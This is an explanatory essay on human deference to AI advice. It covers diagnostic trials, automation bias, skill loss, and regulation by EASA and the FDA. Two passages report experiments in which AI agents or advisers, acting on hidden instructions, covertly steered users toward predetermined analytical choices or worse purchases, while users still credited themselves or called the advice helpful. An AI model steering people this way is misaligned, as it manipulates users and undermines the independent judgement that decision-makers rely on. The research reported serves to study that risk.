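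Another difference, which matters more for deference, is that anyone in the simulation could get all the relevant information about the patient in writing by asking for it. A doctor at the bedside may disagree with an AI system because the patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest. The system's 80 per cent score was not measured in disagreements of that kind, so it is weak evidence of who is right in them.

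Microsoft plans to address some of this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where real patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The work will begin with deciding which patients in the emergency waiting room need care most urgently, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). If the researchers also find out what was wrong with each patient, they can count how often the system and the physicians were each right when they disagreed.

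### When doctors ignore good advice

Using an accurate system doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases, and half of the physicians had access to the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians with access to it had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

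Goh's team suggested that physicians using GPT-4 may have done worse than the model alone because they rejected its correct answers or asked it poor questions, but they tested neither explanation. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Still, the trial shows that a hospital can't assume doctors who use diagnostic software will perform as well as the software does alone.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) provides more direct evidence of doctors discounting good advice. Eight pathologists, four of them senior, diagnosed the same lung samples with and without an AI model's prediction, four weeks apart. Of the 5,264 diagnoses they made with the AI's help, 477 were right where their diagnosis without it had been wrong.

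The AI was right in all but 120 of the 5,264 diagnoses, or 97.7 per cent, while the pathologists using it were right in 91.3 per cent. The published counts imply the following results for the diagnoses where a pathologist's final answer differed from the AI's.

| Who was right | Number of diagnoses |
|---|---|
| The AI | 366 |
| The pathologist | 26 |
| Neither | 1 |

These pathologists were right about one time in 15 when they overruled the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its predictions. Eight pathologists are a small group, and the model may be less accurate on samples prepared in other laboratories. But for the range of samples tested, the pathologists had good reason to defer to the AI and should have done so more often.

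### Complementarity

A hospital could respond to results like these by leaving the pathologists out. The usual argument for keeping them is *complementarity*, which means that a person and a machine together do better than either would alone. The lung pathologists did better with the AI than without it, but they fell short of complementarity because the AI alone would have done even better.

Suppose that a doctor sees the machine's answer and either accepts it or overrides it. The accuracy of the pair is

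m + (share of cases in which the doctor overrides and is right) − (share in which the doctor overrides a correct answer)

where m is the machine's accuracy. The pair beats the machine only if the doctor's overrides correct more errors than they introduce. In the lung study, overrides added 0.5 percentage points and cost 7.

In principle, a physician could often improve on the AI's accuracy. If the physician's and the AI's errors in Microsoft's difficult cases were independent, at least one of them would be right 89 per cent of the time, 6 percentage points more than the AI alone. To gain those points, however, the physician would have to recognise the 6 per cent of cases in which only the physician was right, and accept the AI's diagnosis in the 53 per cent in which only the AI was right.

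In practice people seldom manage this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from various fields that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. It tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as diagnosis. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so there are probably more tasks now where adding a person to the AI makes the results worse.

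Complementarity may depend on how easily the user can check the machine. During a colonoscopy, software can mark a possible *adenoma*, a growth that may turn into cancer, and the doctor can immediately look at that spot again. In Repici and colleagues' trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients with the software and 40.4 per cent without it. Sánchez suggests that checking a complete diagnosis is harder, because it takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would fit both the colonoscopy trials and the GPT-4 trial, but Sánchez presents it as an untested hypothesis.

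Another way to get complementarity is to have a group, rather than one person, combine the human and AI judgments. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish-style alternative to MASAI in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had marked it. This kept the radiologists' readings independent of the AI, and disagreements were discussed rather than automatically decided in favor of either side. The approach takes more of radiologists' time than MASAI's, which cut their workload by nearly half.

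### When doctors follow bad advice

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice seem to suggest the opposite. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
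|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem either. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI consulted a language model about six written cases. For some of them, the researchers planted errors in the model's answers to three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the rest. All 44 had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

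Missing advice can mislead doctors as much as wrong advice. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen an unusually large share of cases that the AI got wrong.

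In one experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Replacing a senior colleague's second opinion with an AI's therefore doesn't necessarily make a hospital's doctors more likely to follow wrong advice. The effect on their accuracy depends on which adviser is wrong more often.

### What planted errors can't show

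Planted-error experiments measure how likely a doctor is to go along with a machine when it is wrong. To decide whether deferring is a good policy, a hospital also needs to know how often the machine is wrong, how much it helps when it is right and how well the doctor would do without it. Dratsch's experiment used an artificial error rate and compared how doctors did with good and bad suggestions, rather than with and without AI.

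As with Skitka's computer aid, whether the advice helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. If radiologists responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in Dratsch's experiment, their overall accuracy would be as follows.

| How often the AI is wrong | Little experience | Extensive experience |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (as in Dratsch's last 40 cases) | 62% | 71% |
| 10% | 74% | 79% |
| 2% | 78% | 82% |

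An inexperienced radiologist who is right 70 per cent of the time unaided would be right less often with the first system and more often with the other two, even if they remained just as susceptible to the machine's errors. Susceptibility would probably rise as errors became rarer, because people check a machine less when it has a good record. Each error would then be more dangerous, but there would be fewer of them.

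The lung study shows how far apart the two measures can be. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes *relative self-reliance*, the share of cases in which people stick to a correct answer after getting wrong advice. The lung pathologists had been right without the AI in at most 39 of the cases where its prediction was wrong, and in 12 of those they switched to the wrong answer. The AI therefore misled them in at least 30 per cent of the cases where it could have. But those 12 cases were only about one in 440 of all 5,264 diagnoses, and the same pathologists gave 366 wrong answers when the AI was right.

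A count of errors doesn't measure how serious they are. If the AI's few mistakes were mostly missed cancers and the doctors' many mistakes were mostly unnecessary tests, patients could still be better off with the doctors' diagnoses.

### A 7 per cent rate of automation bias

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with a real AI model's estimates on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. About half of the model's estimates were highly accurate. The rest had substantial errors that arose naturally, partly because the images came from datasets unlike the model's training data.

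Laboratories need at least 25 per cent tumour cells for one common kind of DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, an expert whose initial estimate was correct followed the model and changed it to an incorrect one. The study's 7 per cent rate of automation bias is a share of all assessments, so the share of initially correct judgements that experts abandoned must be somewhat higher.

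In another 29 assessments, the model moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The difference between 38 and 29 could easily be due to chance. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The AI made their estimates more accurate on average but did not clearly improve the decision that depends on them.

Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. People's estimates of this kind vary a good deal, and an expert who estimates 27 per cent one week and 24 per cent a fortnight later has crossed the line. The study had no control group that made the second estimates without AI, so we can't tell how often this happens.

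Rosbach and colleagues also found that, in their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier judgement and 0.44 to the model's. They call this an anchoring bias. But if two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them is the best policy and reduces the typical error by about 29 per cent. The experts' weights look close to sensible, although they gave the model somewhat too much weight on images where it was poor. Under the countdown, the model's weight rose to 0.48. Experts didn't follow the model to the wrong side more often under the countdown, but when they did, their estimates were off by an average of 28 points instead of 19.

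### Failures that a doctor can't see

Hospitals sometimes adopt a system without knowing how accurate it is. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

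No individual doctor could have discovered this at the bedside. A doctor sees one alert at a time, expects some to be false and may never learn about the cases that produced no alert. A doctor's vigilance is therefore a poor substitute for testing by the hospital, which has to compare the system's output with what happened to its own patients, much as an airline tests its instruments on the ground. Doctors are justified in deferring to the system only as far as that comparison supports it.

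A system can also mislead people by accurately predicting something other than what they need to know. Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it passed over many Black patients who needed help. In a simulation, ranking patients by a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

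Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that AI should be a tool under doctors' authority and not an authority itself, because doctors look for causes while AI finds statistical patterns. Obermeyer's case shows why causes matter. But the pulse oximeter also relies on a curve fitted to data, and doctors rightly believe it over the colour of a patient's lips. The argument is a good reason for doctors to decide what a system must predict and how to test it, but a weaker reason to side with a doctor who disagrees with a system that has passed those tests.

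### Losing the skill to check

Doctors who are meant to catch a machine's errors must be able to find them without its help. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined whether this ability declined at four Polish colonoscopy centres after they introduced AI. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent).

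A drop this large would be unlikely by chance, but the study doesn't establish that AI caused it, because the researchers did not assign patients at random. The patients examined without AI after the centres introduced it may have differed from earlier ones in ways that the statistical adjustments missed, or something else may have changed between the two periods. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had got used to waiting for a prompt, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Three months is too short to tell whether the effect lasts, and Sánchez found no other direct study of it.

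In Repici's trial, AI raised detection by 14 percentage points when it was on, and in Poland, detection fell by 6 points when it was off. If the whole drop was real and both figures applied to the same hospital, AI would increase the number of patients with detected adenomas as long as doctors used it in more than about 30 per cent of colonoscopies. With the 9-point gain from another trial, the threshold would be about 40 per cent. A hospital that always runs the software would therefore have little reason to give it up, though one that often has to work without it might.

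The loss matters more where the hospital relies on the doctor to catch the software's mistakes. A doctor who has stopped searching independently will tend to miss what the software misses, so the two together protect patients little more than the software alone. The hospital may not notice, because results with the AI on could stay good until the software is used on patients unlike those it was tested on.

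Pilots practise this kind of skill by flying with the artificial horizon covered. Hospitals could similarly schedule some readings without AI and record how well each doctor does. Sánchez proposes audits of this kind, but nobody has yet shown that they preserve skill. Doctors working without AI might also miss an adenoma that the software would have marked. For scans, a hospital can avoid this risk by having the doctor commit to a reading before seeing the AI's result. This keeps the doctor in practice and produces a record of every disagreement, which the hospital can use to learn whether the doctor or the AI is usually right.

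## Language models as advisers on matters of judgement

A hospital can count how often its doctors and its software were right, because a biopsy or a later illness eventually settles many cases. But people also ask AI for advice on questions that no test will settle, such as whether to take a job or which of two sound statistical methods to use. They usually ask a language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text and can produce an answer to almost anything. Its operating domain is hard to state, since nobody has tested it on everything people ask. The formula for disagreements doesn't help either when a question has no agreed answer, because neither the machine nor the person has an accuracy to put into it.

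### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Experts who work with AI agents usually assume that they still make the important decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the expected division of labour, in which the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analysed a dataset with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

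The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The board would extend the service to all farms if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, and close it otherwise. The board had not defined productivity, and the analysts had to make four choices before estimating the gain.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
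| How to compare farms | By how much they changed after some of them joined | By their current results, adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | Bigger producers more heavily |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. According to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

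For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent was instructed to favour, and the participant couldn't see the instruction. Another coin flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and give way if the data clearly pointed the other way, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains.

Participants chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the four analytical decisions. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. Suppose that the agent's lean settled a share f of the decisions, and that in the rest participants would have chosen the same option anyway, matching the coin half the time. Then

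f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86

and f is 0.72. On this reading, a coin flip decided nearly three-quarters of the choices.

Some of this influence may not have been deference, because participants may have had no view of their own before the agent offered one. The results for people who had already taken a side are better evidence of deference. These participants were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option than if it agreed with them. 新智元 reports that 60 per cent switched when the agent disagreed.

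The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the earlier choices largely determined what the analysts recommended. The researchers could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or close the service from the agent's leans alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 per cent figure.

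Afterwards, participants could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half felt the recommendation was more their work than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent at all. A manager who asked these analysts to explain their work would have heard good reasons but would rarely have learned that they came from the agent.

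### Whether the analysts were wrong to follow the agent

It isn't clear that the analysts trusted the agent too much. Skitka's students followed instructions that their gauges contradicted, but none of the analysts' options was wrong. An analyst who thought two methods equally good lost nothing by taking the one the agent preferred. The analysts also had some reason to think that a capable agent's preference reflected the data.

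The analysts may also have done better work with AI. The Chinese news site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious errors of method or coding in 6 per cent of the analyses done with AI and 55 per cent of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without. The comparison is weak because the group without AI consisted of only 11 people, who had chosen to work that way.

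Accepting the agent's choice isn't clearly rational either. A coin flip determined the agent's preference, so that preference was no evidence about which method was better. Its arguments were worth considering, but participants heard the best case for only one side. If the coin had landed the other way, most of them would have heard and accepted a case for the other option. An analyst who knew this would have reason to distrust the feeling that the argument had settled the matter. Nobody had told these analysts about the coin, but ordinary users don't know why a model favours one option either, and the reason may have little to do with the question.

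The harm falls mainly on the board, which thinks it is getting an expert's independent judgement. It might ask for a second analysis to be safe. If analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four choices, two of them would agree on all four about 6 per cent of the time. If both use agents that lean the same way, and follow those leans 86 per cent of the time, the figure rises to about 33 per cent. The board could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. The agreement has the same structure as a common-cause failure, although neither analyst has made an error.

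The researchers suggest that an agent should either present the strongest arguments for both options or ask for the user's view first. Presenting both sides seems better. Participants who had already taken a side often gave it up, so stating a view beforehand may not protect it.

Expertise may not protect people much in this situation, because a one-sided case for a valid analysis contains no mistake for an expert to recognise. According to IT之家, neither research experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect, though a trial of 50 people could miss a moderate difference. Expertise does seem to help when there are mistakes to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid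 solutions, while experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output. *Beyond Black Boxes* found, in a randomised experiment with 976 managers, that AI improved the work of experienced managers without inflating their confidence, but made highly educated managers more confident without improving their work.

### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. Some participants also had access to a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, or to answers it had produced earlier. The questions had right answers, but the model almost never gave them. The researchers had chosen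 details that people rarely write about online so that the model would invent something.

In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No money, no AI | No money, with AI | Money, no AI | Money, with AI |
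|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI answered more questions but got only 9.2 per cent right, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. Some of the people with AI must have given up answers they would have got right without it.

The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, people who had no AI reported an average confidence of 30 and got 28 per cent right, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. People with AI reported 76 and got 10 per cent right. When money was at stake, AI raised average confidence from 38 to 74.

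Under the payment rule, a guess makes money on average only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In the third experiment, people who had AI and were playing for money got 16 per cent of questions right, declined 8 per cent and so got about 76 per cent wrong. That works out at an average loss of 36 cents over six questions. Declining all six would have cost them nothing. People without AI lost about 3 cents on average.

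With money at stake, people in the third experiment consulted the AI on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11 to 16 per cent. In the fourth, the advice appeared whether or not people asked for it. The share of right answers still doubled when money was at stake, from 7 to 14 per cent, which suggests that people overruled the advice more often. They also declined to answer slightly more questions, but still far fewer than people without AI.

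These questions, like the planted errors in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, can show how people respond to bad advice but not how often they would get it. Someone who had found chatbots good at film trivia could reasonably expect a right answer. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried three stronger models, which were frequently right on every question but the hardest. People might have been right to answer more questions with help from one of those models. The experiments did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" as completely when the advice is usually good.

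### Neither an instrument nor an expert

People trust a thermometer and a mathematician for different reasons. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that neither kind of reason applies to deep learning, the technique behind language models and most other recent AI. In deep learning, a computer adjusts very many numerical settings until its outputs fit a set of examples. Duede writes about scientists and accepts that they can be justified in relying on such models, but asks what justifies this reliance.

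Duede objects to relying on a model's good track record, the obvious reason to trust it, because developers test a model on data that resembles its training data, and people may use it on data that doesn't. Training can also produce several models that score equally well on a test but behave differently outside it. Scientists who can't interpret a model's workings can rarely tell where it will stop performing well.

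Duede then considers instruments. A rise in temperature makes mercury expand in the same way every time the conditions are right, so people could rely on thermometers before anyone had a theory of why they worked. A computer simulation has no such physical link to what it simulates, but scientists know the principles that its programmers built into it. With deep learning, they have neither a direct physical link nor principles they can state.

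Trust in experts depends on reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because other mathematicians can check the proof. Duede argues that even if a deep learning model has something like reasons, other people can't inspect them. Language models complicate this point because they can write out an argument, but a user who checks that argument is then relying on it rather than on the model. Duede concludes that deep learning needs a new kind of justification, perhaps based on experiments on the models.

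Philosophers known as reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs often enough, even if no one understands how it works. On this view, a demonstrated record of reliability can be enough to justify trusting a language model's advice.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) develops a version of this view, mainly in reply to another critic, Paul Humphreys. Humphreys argued that a single terrible error can mean a program no longer counts as reliable, even if its error rate barely changes. For example, a face-recognition program with an excellent record might identify an innocent person as a criminal. Durán replies that such errors occur when some indicator of the program's reliability was missing, inadequate or incorrect.

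One of Durán's examples is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to store. Engineers had reused the software without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. The software's good record on Ariane 4 was therefore poor evidence that it would work on Ariane 5.

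Durán and Duede are closer than they first appear, since both think that a count of successes alone leaves something out. For a narrow, stable task, the reliabilist seems to have the better case. If a model answers 3,000 test questions without a serious error, its rate of serious errors on questions of that kind is very probably below 1 in 1,000, no matter how poorly we understand how it works. But a chatbot's next question may be of a different kind. And when two options are equally defensible, as in the farm trial, nobody can mark the answers right or wrong, so the agent can't have a record of accuracy on them. Even if reliabilism is correct, it gives an analyst no reason to defer to the agent on those choices.

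### A language model and a gauge

The rule that pilots should trust their instruments depends on several properties that a general-purpose language model mostly lacks.

| Property | Aircraft gauge | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | One, such as airspeed | Whatever the user asks about, however vague |
| Known error | Limits that mechanics can test | Varies with the question and is often unmeasured |
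| Visible failure | Sometimes, through a blank display or a conflict with other dials | Seldom, since a wrong answer can read just like a right one |
| Independent second source | Another instrument that works differently | Another model may have learned from much the same text |
| Persuasive wording | None | Arguments that fit the user's question |
| Changes between versions | Rare, with new tests | Frequent, and new instructions can change the advice without a new version |

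People allow for small errors in instruments almost automatically. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) gives the example of a clock showing 1:55:06. A sensible person concludes that it is about five to two, so an error of half a second does no harm. This doesn't work for an invented fact, such as the wrong colour for a turtle, because it isn't approximately right.

A second model can be a poor check on the first. The three stronger models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried came from three different companies, but all failed a question about what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Comparing the models' answers will expose the problem if the wrong answers differ, but will make the user more confident in a mistake if they match.

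Users also cannot rely on their impression of whether the advice was good. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and these shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, between 79 and 87 per cent of people still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for a neutral adviser.

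Hidden instructions also limit what a test of the model can establish. In the farm trial, the same model recommended opposite methods to different analysts because the instructions differed. A company that tests a model and then adds its own instructions needs to test the model again with those instructions.

The table makes gauges look somewhat better than they are, since speed probes and pulse oximeters can also fail silently. An organisation can make a language model more like a gauge by limiting it to one task, keeping its version and instructions fixed, and measuring its errors on that task.

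### The case for following the model

Human advisers, like language models, lack most of a gauge's properties. They have no certified error rate, they can be persuasive when wrong, and a colleague who gives a second opinion may have read the same books. The alternative to a language model is often the user's own memory, which is no better tested.

Current models outperform most users on a wide range of questions with checkable answers, in subjects including programming and mathematics. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time on some kind of question and the user 60 per cent, and their errors are independent, the model will be right in about 93 per cent of the cases where only one of them is. A user who overrules such a model out of a general distrust of AI will usually be wrong.

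The case is stronger still when checking an answer is easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but only moments to check that 89 × 97 works. Suppose that doing a task unaided takes P minutes, checking an answer takes C minutes, and the model is right with probability m. If the user does the task personally whenever the answer fails the check, the average time is

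C + (1 − m)P

If a task takes 60 minutes to do, a model's answer takes 5 minutes to check, and the model is right 80% of the time, then asking the model first and doing the work only when its answer is wrong takes 17 minutes on average. This saves time whenever checking takes less than the time to do the work multiplied by the model's chance of being right. Even a model that is right one time in ten is worth asking if checking takes less than a tenth as long as doing the work. Strictly, the user isn't deferring to the model, because the user decides what to believe by checking.

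Most checks are imperfect. Iizuka imagines a model whose statements are true with probability a, and a user who correctly tells true statements from false ones with probability b. The chance that a statement the user accepts is true is

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, about 93 per cent of the statements the user accepts are true, so a careful user can get good beliefs from a mediocre source. If fluent wording reduces b to 0.6, the share falls to 69 per cent. At 0.5 the user is guessing, so accepted statements are no more reliable than the rest. Iizuka notes that how well people can filter AI output is still an open question, and the film experiments are not encouraging.

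An analyst in the farm trial could test the agent's code on made-up data with a known answer, and could then reasonably rely on it for the calculations. That test would not show whether the cooperative should care about yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost.

The agent could still help with that question by making the alternatives easy to compare. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, wants to be able to explain how an analysis would change under different choices before putting his name to it. Four choices with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and an agent can run them all. If the estimated gain is above 4 per cent in every analysis, the board can extend the service without settling which method is best. If the estimate is below 3 per cent in half of them, the board has to decide what it means by productivity, and neither the analyst nor the agent should quietly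 decide that for it.

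## What regulators require of machines that advise

Few boards or hospitals can test an AI adviser thoroughly themselves, so they depend on regulators to decide what evidence its maker must produce. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) focuses on proof that a system works under stated conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical software to regulate partly by whether a doctor can check its advice. The EU's AI Act requires that a person can overrule the system.

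### Aviation: stating where a system works

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much they do. A Level 1 system assists a person by presenting information or suggesting a decision. A Level 2 system can also act, under the person's direction or supervision, and a Level 3 system decides and acts with little or no supervision. Software that suggests diverting to another airport would be Level 1. If it also reprogrammed the route once the pilot agreed, it would be Level 2.

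In November 2025 EASA responded to the AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications prepare the industry for Level 1 and 2 systems, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to each part of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, in September 2026 the agency was still working on this adaptation and on Level 3 systems.

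EASA wants developers to document the operating domain of the whole system and, separately, the conditions for the part that contains the trained model, called the *operational design domain*. For example, the developer of a camera system that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway might limit it to daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres and paved runways. A crew landing at night would then know to disregard it.

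Testing the whole domain is harder than describing it. If the developer divides six conditions, such as light, visibility and runway surface, into four bands each, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. A test set of 20,000 images averages about five per combination, and may have none for a rare combination such as low sun on a wet runway. The system could fail there and still get a high overall score, much as speed probes passed every inspection but failed in ice crystals.

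The usual way of certifying software, tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, doesn't suit a trained model because nobody writes a requirement for each of its numerical settings. EASA's substitute is *learning assurance*, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) describes as the equivalent of development assurance for traditional software. The developer must produce evidence about the data, the training and the model's performance on new cases. In a September 2026 summary, EASA also lists performance monitoring and configuration control, which keeps the approved version from changing unnoticed.

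Tests alone can't show that a system is safe enough for the most critical functions. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log those hours. Regulators can accept weaker evidence for a system that only advises, because the pilot may catch its mistakes. But Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX also relied on pilots to contain a fault, so developers should still test whether pilots can do this, even when a system is labelled advisory.

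Werner later criticised EASA's framework for giving developers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operating conditions into evidence about the model (*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, 2026).

EASA also wants explanations, both for the engineers and investigators who study a system and for the crews who use it. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further. It considers "black box" systems, whose workings people can't understand or track, unsuitable, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A strict reading of this view could exclude a system with an excellent record. An investigator who has months can use a trace of a system's workings to find a fault, but a pilot who has 35 seconds can't. A clear sign that the system has left its operating domain would help the pilot more.

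The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan and sets no requirements. The agency intends to begin with lower-risk uses and to build on its existing certification methods. It distinguishes *learned* AI, whose settings stay fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. Because a learning model changes, earlier tests may no longer apply to it. The roadmap also advises people to treat AI as a tool, so that responsibility stays with its designers and users.

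### Medicine: whether a doctor can check the advice

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. Makers can sell exempt software without the FDA's review. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or repeated measurements such as a heart trace.
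- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

The conditions are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is not binding. Software that fails a condition is a device, so the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective, but failing a condition does not make the software illegal.

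The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what information their software uses, how they developed it and how it performed in clinical studies, so that doctors can independently review its advice. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for the patient. One of the agency's examples of software that allows such review lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's records match the criteria in a medical guideline. In another example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram, but it doesn't qualify because the doctor can't see which information it used, which variables mattered or whether the test cases were independent of the training cases.

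A doctor using the kidney software can look up the guideline and find out whether the recommendation is correct. If the maker of the mammogram software disclosed everything, a doctor could judge whether the training cases resembled the patient. This would help the doctor recognise the limits of the software's operating domain, but the doctor might still be unable to tell whether the advice was right.

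Software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review condition because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review its advice. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can pass, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Software that recommends care for chronic back pain can also pass, unless it covers back injuries that may need immediate treatment.

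Until January 2026, the FDA assessed urgency under the condition about recommendations, but it now does so under a different condition, which urgent software fails. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the overall approach as unchanged. However, the move excludes urgent software from a new concession. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets all the other conditions.

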